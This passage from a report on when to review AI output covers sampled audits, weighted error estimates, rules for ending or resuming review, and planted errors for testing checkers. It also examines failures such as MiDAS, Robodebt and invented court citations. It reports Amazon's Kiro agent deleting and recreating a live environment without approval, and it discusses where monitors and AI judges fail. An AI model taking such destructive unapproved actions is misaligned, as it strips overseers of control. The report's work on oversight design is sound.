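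Monitors that read a model's internal activity could help, and Anthropic already runs some that translate this activity into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. But they can catch more problems when added to other monitors, and their mistakes may overlap less with those of monitors that read only text. Most companies can't use them, because customers who use a closed model over the internet have no access to its internal activity. These companies can monitor what their agents write and do, but have to rely on the supplier to monitor what happens inside the model.

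## Auditing samples and deciding when to check less

The invented firm doesn't review its meeting summaries, because it believes that 5 percent of them are wrong and that each error costs $10. If the second figure is far too low, the firm has no way of noticing, since nobody opens the summaries to check them. At that error rate, review would be worthwhile if an average error cost more than $100. It would cost that much if 1 wrong summary in 50 misstated something like an agreed price and lost the firm $5,000. (The firm's figures are still illustrative.)

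To find out, the firm has to audit a random sample of summaries and ask what people did with each wrong one. An auditor who reads 20 summaries a day will find one of these expensive errors about every 50 working days. That is slow, but without an audit the firm might never connect the loss to the summary.

The choice has to be random because auditors left to themselves tend to pick items that look doubtful. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, warn that auditing mostly low-confidence answers misses the errors among confident ones. Missed errors can greatly distort an estimate. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), about 95 percent of the items an AI flagged deserved the flag, but errors among the unflagged items still made an estimate based on the flags nearly 40 percent too low. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes company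 teams that guard against this by randomly sampling some high-confidence outputs in addition to sending low-confidence ones to experts.

### Estimating an overall error rate

An audit can sample doubtful or high-tier items more heavily, provided that every item has some chance of selection and the firm knows that chance. To estimate the overall error rate, the firm weights each wrong item it finds by one divided by the item's chance of selection. It then adds up the weights and divides the sum by the total number of items.

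Suppose the firm again sorts its refund replies by the AI's stated confidence. Over 20 working days, an audit might look like this:

| Refund replies | Number | Audited | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9,000 | 200 | 45 | 2 | 90 |
| Doubtful | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 31 | 310 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | | 33 | 400 |

The auditors found errors in 11 percent of the replies they read, but the weighted estimate is 400 errors in 10,000 replies, or 4 percent. The unweighted figure is too high because a third of the audited replies came from a tenth of all replies. The same calculation works for risk tiers. To estimate losses instead of errors, the firm multiplies each error's weight by its cost.

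Rarely sampled groups make the estimate noisy. One more error among the confident replies would have raised the estimate from 4 to 4.45 percent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 5.5 percent. When the chance of selection varies between items, the firm can divide by the sum of the audited items' weights instead of the known total. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) uses this method, which adds a slight bias but reduces the noise.

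The ideal split of a fixed number of audits, which gives the most precise estimate, makes each group's share proportional to its size times √(q(1 − q)), where *q* is the group's error rate. For the refund replies, that means auditing 198 confident and 102 doubtful ones, almost the split in the table. Nobody knows the error rates before the first audit, but sampling each group in proportion to its size can work nearly as well. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of an AI model's exam answers, grouped by stated confidence. With 200 audits, the typical error in the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number, 2.46 when each group's number was proportional to its size, and 2.41 with the ideal split.

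A monitor's verdicts can make the estimate more precise. The firm averages the monitor's estimated chance of an error across all items, audits a random sample, and corrects the average using the weighted differences between the auditors' findings and the monitor's estimates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that the result is unbiased even if the monitor is poor. Measuring the monitor's average error rates once and using them to correct all its later verdicts is much riskier. In a simulation with four AI agents, that method's estimate of an agent's success rate was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, compared with less than 0.3 points for random audits.

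A monitor's average accuracy is misleading here because its accuracy depends on what it reads. In data that Ameur and colleagues cite, three AI judges recognized 84 to 88 percent of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest third.

### How many clean items it takes to stop reviewing

The firm can stop reviewing a task once it has good evidence that the error rate is below the review threshold. If the true rate is *q*, the chance that *n* audited items are all clean is (1 − q)^n, which falls below 5 percent when *n* exceeds about 3/q. After *n* clean items, the firm can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when a report gives a zero complication rate. An operation with no complications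 in 100 patients could still have a true rate of 3 percent.

To stop reviewing, then, the firm needs about 3 divided by the review threshold, all clean.

| Task | Review threshold | Clean items needed | Time to produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund replies | 1.33% | 225 | Half a day |
| Claim denials | 0.2% | 1,500 | 37 days |
| Production code changes | 0.075% | 4,000 | 67 days |

Since the threshold is *wa/L*, the number needed is *3L/(wa)*, which doubles when the stakes double. High-stakes work also tends to come in smaller volumes, so the firm takes even longer to collect the evidence.

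The test is so strict that an AI system with half the threshold error rate would pass only 22 percent of the time, and one with a tenth of the threshold rate would pass 74 percent of the time. The firm could allow one error and audit 356 refund replies instead of 225, but it has to choose before it starts. People who check the results every day and stop when they look good enough will often fool themselves. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which somebody recalculated an ordinary 95 percent interval after every item, up to 3,000 items. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5 percent of the audits. A method designed for repeated looks did so in 99.5 percent, but its intervals were wider.

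The count must also come from thorough checks of the AI's drafts before anyone corrects them. With ten reviewers, the firm spends 1.7 minutes on each refund reply, enough to find only about a third of the errors. It would need about 660 clean reviews of that length to learn as much as it would from 225 clean audits.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes software that can let an AI agent perform a type of action without approval after ten clean approvals in a row. By the paper's calculation, ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 percent, and it proposes requiring 29 to 149, depending on the action. Because each rejection resets the count to zero, an agent whose failure rate is exactly the maximum allowed would need six to seven times as many approvals on average to qualify. Thirteen types of action, including deleting a code repository, always require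 approval because they cannot be undone.

If the firm stopped reviewing code when the error rate reached the threshold of 0.075 percent, a $20,000 error would still reach the live service about every 22 working days. The firm has decided that these errors cost no more than reviewing, but its managers should expect them.

It can start saving time before it reaches 4,000 clean changes. After 600 clean changes, or ten days' work, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.5 percent, and can cut each review from 63 minutes to 28. An organization can also release some answers unreviewed and keep reviewing the rest. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts evaluate answers from a pilot, and the organization picks the rule that releases the most answers unreviewed while keeping errors among them below a set limit. The experts have to evaluate answers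 that the rule would actually release, because the average over all answers can be good even if many of those are wrong.

### Why a new model version restarts the count

A clean record is evidence about the system that produced it. If the supplier replaces the coding model on day 60, the firm has 3,600 clean changes from a model it no longer uses. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), a standard for inspecting batches of goods, is meant for one producer using one process, and inspectors apply it separately to any other process. Ameur and colleagues' guarantee for repeated looks also holds only while the agent stays the same. New instructions or tools can change an AI system's errors as much as a new model does, so they should restart the count too.

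The count for code takes more than three months of working days, so a firm whose supplier updates the model every quarter will never finish it. The firm could pay to stay on an old version, but would then miss the new one's improvements. It could also run both versions on a few hundred saved tasks. That would quickly expose a large drop in quality, but a few hundred tasks are too few to show that the error rate is below 0.075 percent.

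### Switching rules from factories

Factories decide how much to inspect with a method called acceptance sampling, which the US military developed into a full system during the Second World War to avoid inspecting every munition. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, an inspector draws a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample has no more than a set number of bad items. For batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items and a quality limit of 1.5 percent, the American version uses these plans:

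| Inspection | Sample | Most bad items allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 | 5 |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 |
| Reduced | 50 | 2 |

The inspector starts with normal inspection and changes plans according to recent results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the international version of these rules. If two batches out of five or fewer fail, the inspector moves to tightened inspection and returns to normal after five accepted batches in a row. Sampling stops if five batches fail under tightened inspection. The inspector can move to reduced inspection after 10 to 15 good batches in a row, depending on the plan, but must leave reduced inspection if one batch fails. The 2026 edition of the standard also allows inspectors to skip some batches at random when quality has been consistently good.

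Normal inspection would be a poor test for deciding whether to stop reviewing the firm's refund replies, even though their volume of 2,500 a week fits these plans and the 1.5 percent limit is close to their review threshold. At their current error rate of 4 percent, three times the threshold, the replies would still pass in 62 percent of weeks. Factory plans are lenient because they are also meant to keep a good supplier's batches from being rejected by bad luck. The clean-sample rule is better for deciding when to stop reviewing, and the switching rules for deciding when to start again.

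For refund replies, the firm could combine them as follows:

| Current checking | Check less when | Check more when |
|---|---|---|
| No AI; people write the replies | Somebody has fixed the cause of the trouble: return to full review | Not applicable |
| Review of every reply | A planned audit of 225 drafts finds no errors | Reviews and repairs take longer than writing by hand for five weeks: stop using the AI |
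| Audit of 50 replies a week, no review | Never | An audit finds more than two errors, or the model, instructions or tools change: return to full review |

As in the factory rules, one bad result ends the lighter checking. When the firm resumes a suspended task, it starts with full review. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, sampling similarly restarts at the tightened stage after a stoppage.

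The weekly audit has to be large enough to detect a rise in errors. If the error rate in refund replies went back up to 4 percent, an audit of 50 replies would find more than two errors in only 32 percent of weeks. The firm would then take about three weeks on average to react, while losing about $9,000 a week more than with full review. An audit of 75 would cut the average delay to under two weeks. If each reply takes ten minutes to audit, the 25 extra replies cost $250 a week and save about $12,000 each time the error rate rises this much, so they are worth auditing if that happens at least once a year.

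High-stakes tasks leave much less room for delay in noticing errors. Suppose the firm stopped reviewing code, audited 6 of the 60 daily changes, and resumed review as soon as an audit found one error. If 5 percent of changes started going wrong again, the firm would take nearly four days on average to find out, and the errors would cost it $60,000 a day in the meantime.

### Planting errors to test the checkers

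When few errors get through, the firm learns little about how well its reviewers are doing by auditing finished work. With ten reviewers working to plan, it releases a faulty code change about once every 11 working days. Even if it audited every change, it would find only about 20 faulty ones a year. It can learn faster by planting known errors among the items they review and counting how many they catch.

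If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 2√(p(1 − p)/n). For a catch rate near 80 percent, the firm needs about 60 planted errors to estimate the rate within 10 percentage points and about 250 to estimate it within 5. When reviewers catch every planted error, the formula gives a margin of zero, so an exact calculation is better. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, a safety check stopped all 23 forbidden actions, which is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 85 percent.

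Suppose the firm plants one faulty code change each working day for 12 weeks. Reviewing all 60 changes, at 53 minutes each and $1.98 a minute, costs about $6,300. If the reviewers work as well as the firm's plan assumes, they will catch about 58. If they catch 45, their true catch rate is probably between 62 and 85 percent. At 75 percent, the firm is losing about $15,000 a day to escaped code errors, rather than the $1,790 in its plan. Sixty planted errors are too few to compare the ten reviewers, since each would see only six.

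The result is reliable only to the extent that planted errors resemble real ones. Reid and colleagues suggest using known bad outputs and near misses from the organization's own history as well as invented failures. For old cases, they recommend first establishing the right answer with plenty of time, then checking whether reviewers find it under their normal workload. Planted errors should appear in long items as well as short ones. They also make errors more common, so reviewers may catch a larger share than on days without planted errors. For the same reason, the firm may want to keep some planted errors in the queue permanently.

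The firm has to count false alarms as well as catches because a single accuracy figure can mislead. Choi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge GPT-5.5's exam answers, and its verdicts were right 84 percent of the time. But GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5 percent of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done almost as well. Using Claude's verdicts to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy would have taken four times as many human-checked answers as auditing a random sample directly. Only six of 56 such pairs of models would have saved any human checking.

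Monitors read quickly, so a firm can test one with 1,000 planted errors and estimate a 90 percent catch rate to within two percentage points. That precision is misleading if the 1,000 errors are variations on a few mistakes.

Planted errors must never take effect. The firm should plant them in copies of old items, so that no customer is waiting for an answer, and keep a list of them that reviewers can't see. The software that releases approved work should check every item against that list and hold any match. The firm should test this block with a harmless item before planting any errors. At the end of each day, it should account for every planted item, tell the reviewers which ones they missed, and remove all the planted items from the work records, the error statistics and any AI training data.

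### Choosing between review procedures

A firm may also want to know which reviewer to use, or whether review helps at all. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives an example in which two AI models each answered 803 of 1,000 exam questions correctly on their own. Both also reviewed a third model's answers, of which 786 were right. The first reviewer corrected 98 errors but changed 122 right answers to wrong ones, which lowered the number of right answers to 762. The second corrected 93 errors and spoiled only 66 right answers, which raised the number to 813. A firm that chose between them by exam score could have picked the first and ended up worse off than with no review.

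Bui and Mai show that an auditor can choose among procedures by verifying far fewer than all of their answers. Items on which all the procedures give the same answer cannot change their ranking, so the auditor can skip them. The auditor verifies the items on which they disagree and stops when no rival could overtake the leader by more than a set margin, even if every remaining answer favored the rival.

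On batches of 700 exam questions, with a margin of seven answers, the method needed an average of 222.7 verified answers. Verifying questions in random order took 599. Most of the saving came from skipping the agreements, since verifying the disagreements first, in random order, took only 250.2. On new questions, the procedures chosen this way were right 79.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for those chosen by the reviewers' own exam scores. Verifying all 700 answers led to about the same accuracy, so the method reduces checking but doesn't improve the choices. In a second test, on numerical reports, it chose no better than the exam-score method.

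The choice is guaranteed only for the batch that the auditor examined, and a new prompt or model requires another test. The guarantee also doesn't show whether the best procedure is any good. In a third test, Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The two methods disagreed on only five reports, and checking those five proved that the methods were equally accurate, but checking all 48 showed that each method was right on only eight.

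## Failures in which review was missing, nominal or misdirected

In the best-documented failures, outsiders found mistakes that the organizations might have caught by auditing their own work. Benefit claimants and their lawyers exposed faults in two government systems, an academic spotted false references in a consultant's report, and judges looked up cited court cases and found that they did not exist.

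The review that should have come earlier failed in one of three ways: nobody reviewed the work, someone approved it without checking the part that was wrong, or people checked something other than the source of the error.

Two of the largest failures, in Michigan and Australia, involved conventional programs that applied fixed rules to records, not generative AI. They are still useful evidence about oversight because both agencies automated high-stakes decisions and had to choose how many of them a person would review.

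### Decisions that nobody reviewed

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to decide which claimants had committed fraud. The agency was under financial pressure and had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency stopped the benefits of people accused of fraud and could take money from their wages and tax refunds. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt.

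MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015. The state re-examined some of them and found that 93 percent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That rate applies to findings that no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The agency then went through about 28,000 other cases, and State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reached that year. The state's distinction between the two groups suggests that employees took part in the second group of decisions. If they did, their involvement helped but still left nearly half of the re-examined accusations wrong.

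The cause was very likely a lack of human review. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions. When claimants challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, on top of earlier refunds, to settle a lawsuit that Carr says covered about 3,000 people.

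Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a check that officers had done by hand. For years the welfare department had compared the income people declared with their tax records. It could investigate only about 20,000 mismatches a year, so officers picked the files most likely to involve a large overpayment. They then contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for payroll records. In 2016 the new system began sending about 20,000 letters a week, according to Meers, Durvasula and colleagues in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. The department expected to complete 783,000 assessments in a year, which would have taken its officers about 39 years at the old pace.

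The letters told people to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the tax figure, the software spread their income evenly over the period and raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was above the limit. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. If the employer had reported only a total for the year, the software would treat the student as having earned A$800 a fortnight while on benefits, and raise a debt.

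A royal commission investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. In-house lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the commission's conclusion that 60 percent of the planned interventions could therefore be expected to produce probably inaccurate debts. The commission blamed an intense drive for savings, a lack of interest in whether the scheme was legal, and dishonesty by officials who concealed that it wasn't.

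Australia's prime minister said the scheme unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 526,000 people (*Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them. It estimated that the scheme cost the government A$971 million and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

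A much less serious failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, did involve a modern AI agent. In December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A tool customers use to examine their spending was unavailable for 13 hours.

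Amazon disputes that AI was at fault. The company says in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that an engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also says that the interruption affected one service and prompted no customer inquiries. In both Amazon's account and the one it disputes, nobody had to approve the deletion. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

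### Review in name only

A lawyer who signs a court filing takes responsibility for its contents, so every filing by a lawyer has in principle been reviewed. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and page numbers, and lawyers have submitted them to judges. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database listed 712 cases in late December 2025. By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-software vendor.

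Many of these filings had no professional reviewer. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions from 2024 that involve a lawyer, 207 from 2025 and 361 so far from 2026. These make up about two-fifths of the US total. Most of the rest presumably concern people who represented themselves.

Fines on lawyers are usually modest. Vaquill reports that in 2026 federal appeals courts fined one lawyer $2,500, fined two others $15,000 each, and fined another two $2,500 each and suspended them for six months. Some of these courts said they had increased the penalty because the lawyers were not candid afterward. Paying for the other side's wasted time can cost a lawyer more than the fine. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 for the hours it had spent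 dealing with the fabrications.

Totals for all courts are unreliable. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* puts US penalties in the first quarter of 2026 at about $145,000, including only $250 in February. One of the $2,500 appeals-court fines dates from February 18, so the tally must be incomplete.

The consulting firm Deloitte made the same kind of mistake in a report that was itself meant to be a check. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the firm for about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. The department published the report in July 2025. According to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025), it contained three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version removed more than a dozen false references and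 footnotes.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors. Emails released by the department, DEWR, show that a journalist passed on an academic's concerns, including about works attributed to the law scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* reports that Deloitte admitted it had used AI, apologized to the department's head in October and agreed to give up its final payment. People at both Deloitte and the department presumably read the report before it came out, but they could have read it closely for its argument without checking the footnotes.

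### Review aimed at the wrong thing

Robodebt did get an outside review while it was running. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Meers and colleagues, who worked in the Ombudsman's office, write that the office was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department, and reasoned that the system would calculate a correct debt if people entered their fortnightly income properly. The inquiry therefore concentrated on whether the website was usable, the letters were clear and people could get help.

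Those were real problems, and the department agreed to fix them. But for people who never replied, the department had only an annual total, which could not show what they had earned in a given fortnight. Clearer letters would have reduced the number of wrong debts, but raising a debt by averaging would still have been unlawful. The scheme continued for more than two years after the Ombudsman reported.

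The Ombudsman was not solely to blame for missing this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the two departments involved had deceived the office and concealed critical information, including the 2014 legal advice. An organization can steer a reviewer toward harmless questions by controlling which documents the reviewer sees. The commission recommended that the government consider creating a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies publish the rules their software follows for independent experts to examine.

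The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026 may be another example, but its cause is unsettled. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to Erfan's (2026) summary of a Bloomberg report, Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The summary appears in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter post that is openly hostile to the administration.

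The site had once been a military facility. According to US officials cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), intelligence analysts noticed its change of use in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at the command running the operation reportedly expected Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to flag outdated information. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

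The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October 2026. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. If he and the press accounts are right, the person who approved the strike may have assumed that software had already checked how old the data was.

### What the missing checks would have cost

As a rough comparison, suppose a Michigan examiner had needed two hours to review each accusation, at the invented firm's price of $1 a minute. Reviewing all 53,633 would have taken about 107,000 hours, or about 33 people's work over the 22 months, and cost $6.4 million. That is less than a third of the $20 million settlement, and it would have added 14 percent to the price of the system, which InsuranceNewsNet put at $47 million. The agency had to pay people to go through the cases anyway, after it had taken the money.

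The settlement averages about $6,700 for each of the 3,000 people it covered. If a wrongful accusation costs that much and an examiner needs an average of two hours, or $120, to find the error, review is worthwhile when more than 1.8 percent of accusations are false ($120 divided by $6,700). The state confirmed that more than 20,000 of the accusations, at least 37 percent, were false. The harm from a false accusation would have to be 20 times smaller to justify skipping review, and $6,700 is probably far too low an estimate for somebody who lost a house.

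A small audit would have been enough to reveal the problem. Picking ten accusations at random and asking for the evidence behind each would have taken an examiner 20 hours and cost $1,200. Even at an error rate of 37 percent, the chance that all ten would be sound is about 1 percent.

Only cruder estimates are possible for the other cases. In the table, the costs of checking are illustrative, and the costs of failure come from the accounts above.

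| Failure | A check that might have prevented it | Illustrative cost of the check | Known cost of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Two hours' review of every accusation | $6.4 million | $20 million settlement, plus refunds |
| Robodebt | An outside legal opinion on averaging before launch | A$50,000 | A$565 million net by 2023, then A$475 million in compensation |
| AWS interruption | Ten minutes of a second engineer's time | $10 | 13 hours without one tool |
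| Invented citations in one filing | Looking up 30 cases at five minutes each, at $300 an hour | $750 | Fines of $2,500 to $15,000 per lawyer; over $55,000 in fees in one case |
| Deloitte's report | Looking up 150 references at six minutes each, at A$200 an hour | A$3,000 | Final payment on a A$440,000 contract, and the firm's embarrassment |

The table exaggerates the case for checking, which looks like a bargain in every row. The last three rows compare the price of one check with the loss from one failure, but nobody knew in advance which filing or change would fail. A law firm would have to check all of its AI-assisted filings to stop the bad one. At $750 a filing, this pays if more than about 1.4 percent of them contain an invented case and the loss from each is $55,000. If the loss is $15,000, it pays above 5 percent. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many AI-assisted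 filings contain an invented case, and the rate surely varies with the tool and the lawyer.

The same correction could change the answer for AWS. Suppose engineers there let agents make 10,000 changes a year to systems like this one, and one causes an interruption. Reviewing each change for ten minutes would take almost 1,700 hours and cost $100,000, to prevent one interruption that, by Amazon's account, no customer asked about. Requiring approval only for deletions would cost far less.

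### Why incidents are weak evidence about review

An office that skips a check and comes to no harm doesn't make the news. Suppose 10,000 offices use AI to draft letters, and 9,000 of them don't review the drafts. If 1 percent of offices in both groups have a public failure, 90 of the 100 failures will come from offices without review, even though review made no difference. The share of incidents in which review was missing is therefore informative only if we also know how often review was missing when nothing went wrong. None of the accounts of these failures gives that figure.

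Charlotin says the database covers only decisions in which a court established or at least discussed the use of AI, not the wider set of filings with fake citations or AI-written text. A case enters it only if somebody notices the error and a judge writes about it. The threefold rise since December could therefore reflect more use of AI, more suspicion among judges, or both.

The sample is also tilted toward errors that are easy to check. Anyone with a legal database can find out in minutes that a case doesn't exist. It takes much longer to show that a real case doesn't support a lawyer's argument, so fewer of those errors are discovered. Deloitte's false references were likewise easier to spot than a subtle mistake in its analysis of the penalty system would have been. Managers who learn only from published incidents may check citations thoroughly and reasoning hardly at all.

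People whom MiDAS wrongly accused had good reason to complain and eventually found lawyers. Anyone who wrongly received a benefit would have kept quiet, so the scandals provide almost no evidence about errors in the claimant's favor.

Hindsight also makes missed checks look worse, because failing to look up a book seems inexcusable once a reader knows the book does not exist. A reviewer with one day to check Deloitte's report before publication would have had to divide it among the references, the legal argument, the findings about the software and the recommendations, and could have spent the day sensibly and still missed the false footnotes. A fairer test is whether a reasonable estimate of error rates and stakes, made beforehand, would have called for the check. MiDAS fails this test badly, because even a very optimistic agency should have checked a small sample of accusations before seizing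 people's wages. Lawyers who don't look up AI-supplied citations have also failed it since the first US court case over invented citations in 2023. It is less clear that Amazon fails the test.

More review would not have prevented some of these failures. Robodebt's 2015 trials included a manual version, in which officers handled the cases but still relied on the annual tax figure when a person did not respond, so they raised debts on the same faulty basis as the software did later. A worker at the welfare agency also told a journalist in 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. Doubling the number of officers would have achieved little under those instructions. The scheme lacked anyone with the authority to stop it who was willing to listen.

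An approval step might not have saved the AWS system either. Like most testers in Anthropic's experiment, an engineer who trusted Kiro enough to let it work alone might have approved the dangerous command.

Of these cases, the Michigan figures come closest to comparing reviewed and unreviewed work. The gap between 93 percent and 47.5 percent is large, but the agency did not assign cases to employees at random. For example, MiDAS may have decided alone when claimants never answered its questions, and those decisions could have been wrong more often no matter who made them. Incidents are more useful for showing how a check can fail than for measuring how much checking helps.

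### Checking that cost more than it saved

Excessive review rarely causes a scandal, so there is less evidence of it. Most of that evidence comes from cases where somebody measured the harm from both too much and too little review, such as Deming's television maker and the Swedish screening trial.

Robodebt is partly an example of misdirected review. Nobody properly checked the debts the software calculated, but the scheme was a huge program for checking what welfare recipients had declared. Officers had already been reviewing the 20,000 most suspicious files each year, and the royal commission thought that these had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. The department then extended the search to 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. It seems to have assumed that the remaining files would each yield as much as the most suspicious ones.

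The program cost more than twice what it saved. Much of the A$971 million went on suspending and unwinding an unlawful scheme, so the figure does not prove that lawful checks on the same files would have lost money. It does cast doubt on the idea that the government should have hired enough officers to examine every mismatch. Keeping the old 20,000 reviews would probably have been better than either the scheme or a full manual check.

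Michigan's unemployment agency may have swung from too little review to too much. A state audit found about 800,000 fraud investigations still open in December 2022, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, the news outlet of a free-market think tank. The agency had made no payments in nearly 80 percent of them. Some of those claims were no doubt fraudulent, and the agency was right not to pay them during the pandemic's wave of fraud. But honest claimants waiting for investigation also go unpaid, and the audit figures don't include how many there were. The figures are weak evidence of over-checking, though they do show that holding every doubtful case for investigation can create a backlog that harms honest claimants.

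In March 2026, after a later series of outages at Amazon, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that the online store's availability had "not been good recently". The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that an internal briefing linked a trend of incidents to changes made with generative AI. Junior and mid-level engineers would reportedly need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon disputes this account of its review process, according to Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026). The company also told Fortune that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code, according to the technology blog hackernoobtips.

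Whatever Amazon actually did, a rule like this treats a change to a help page and a change to the payment system alike. Suppose a company makes 2,000 AI-assisted changes a day, 100 of them to critical systems. Half a percent of the changes are faulty, and a faulty change costs $3,000 in an ordinary system and $100,000 in a critical one. A senior engineer spends 15 minutes on each review at $2 a minute and catches half of the faults. (These figures are illustrative.)

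| Changes that need approval | Daily cost of review | Daily losses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 ordinary changes | $57,000 | $14,250 |
| 100 critical changes | $3,000 | $25,000 |
| All 2,000 | $60,000 | $39,250 |

Reviewing every change costs the company about $21,000 a day more than it saves, while reviewing only the critical changes saves it a net $22,000 a day. After an embarrassing outage, a rule that covers every change is easier to announce, and the extra work is spread over hundreds of senior engineers who each lose part of an afternoon.

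## Who pays for errors, and how to charge for oversight

Michigan's unemployment agency saved its examiners' time by not having them review fraud findings, but the people it wrongly accused bore most of the harm. An organization pays for all of its checking but often bears only part of the loss from an error it misses. If it weighs only its own costs and losses, it will check too little even when all its estimates are right. Catalini and colleagues' prediction that firms will deploy AI without verifying it is based on this same division of costs and losses.

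The invented firm has so far counted the whole loss from every error. Suppose that of the $5,000 lost to a wrongful claim denial, only $1,000 falls on the firm and the claimant bears the other $4,000. The table compares the firm's best choice when it counts the whole loss with its best choice when it counts only its own fifth. (The figures are illustrative, with reviewer time at $1 a minute.)

| 40 claim denials a day | Firm counts the whole loss | Firm counts only its own fifth |
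|---|---|---|
| Best review time | 27 min | 11 min |
| Denials that go out wrong | 0.2% | 1% |
| Daily cost of review | $1,083 | $439 |
| Daily loss to the firm from errors | $80 | $400 |
| Daily loss to claimants from errors | $320 | $1,600 |

By ignoring the claimants' share, the firm gains $324 a day and costs claimants $1,280. If it treated refund replies the same way, it would stop reviewing them, because an unchecked reply would cost it $2.40 on average, less than the $4 cost of an average search. A firm with only ten reviewers that ignored the claimants' share only for denials would cut the review of denials from 20 minutes to 6. Most of the time saved would go to code changes and refunds, where it still counted the full loss.

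The same thing happens between departments. A development team that skips review meets its deadline, and the support desk deals with the complaints.

### When the worker's best choice is not the employer's

Individual workers face a similar choice, which Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The worker picks the option with the best personal balance of reward, penalty and effort. The employer gains or loses more from the outcome and bears only part of the effort.

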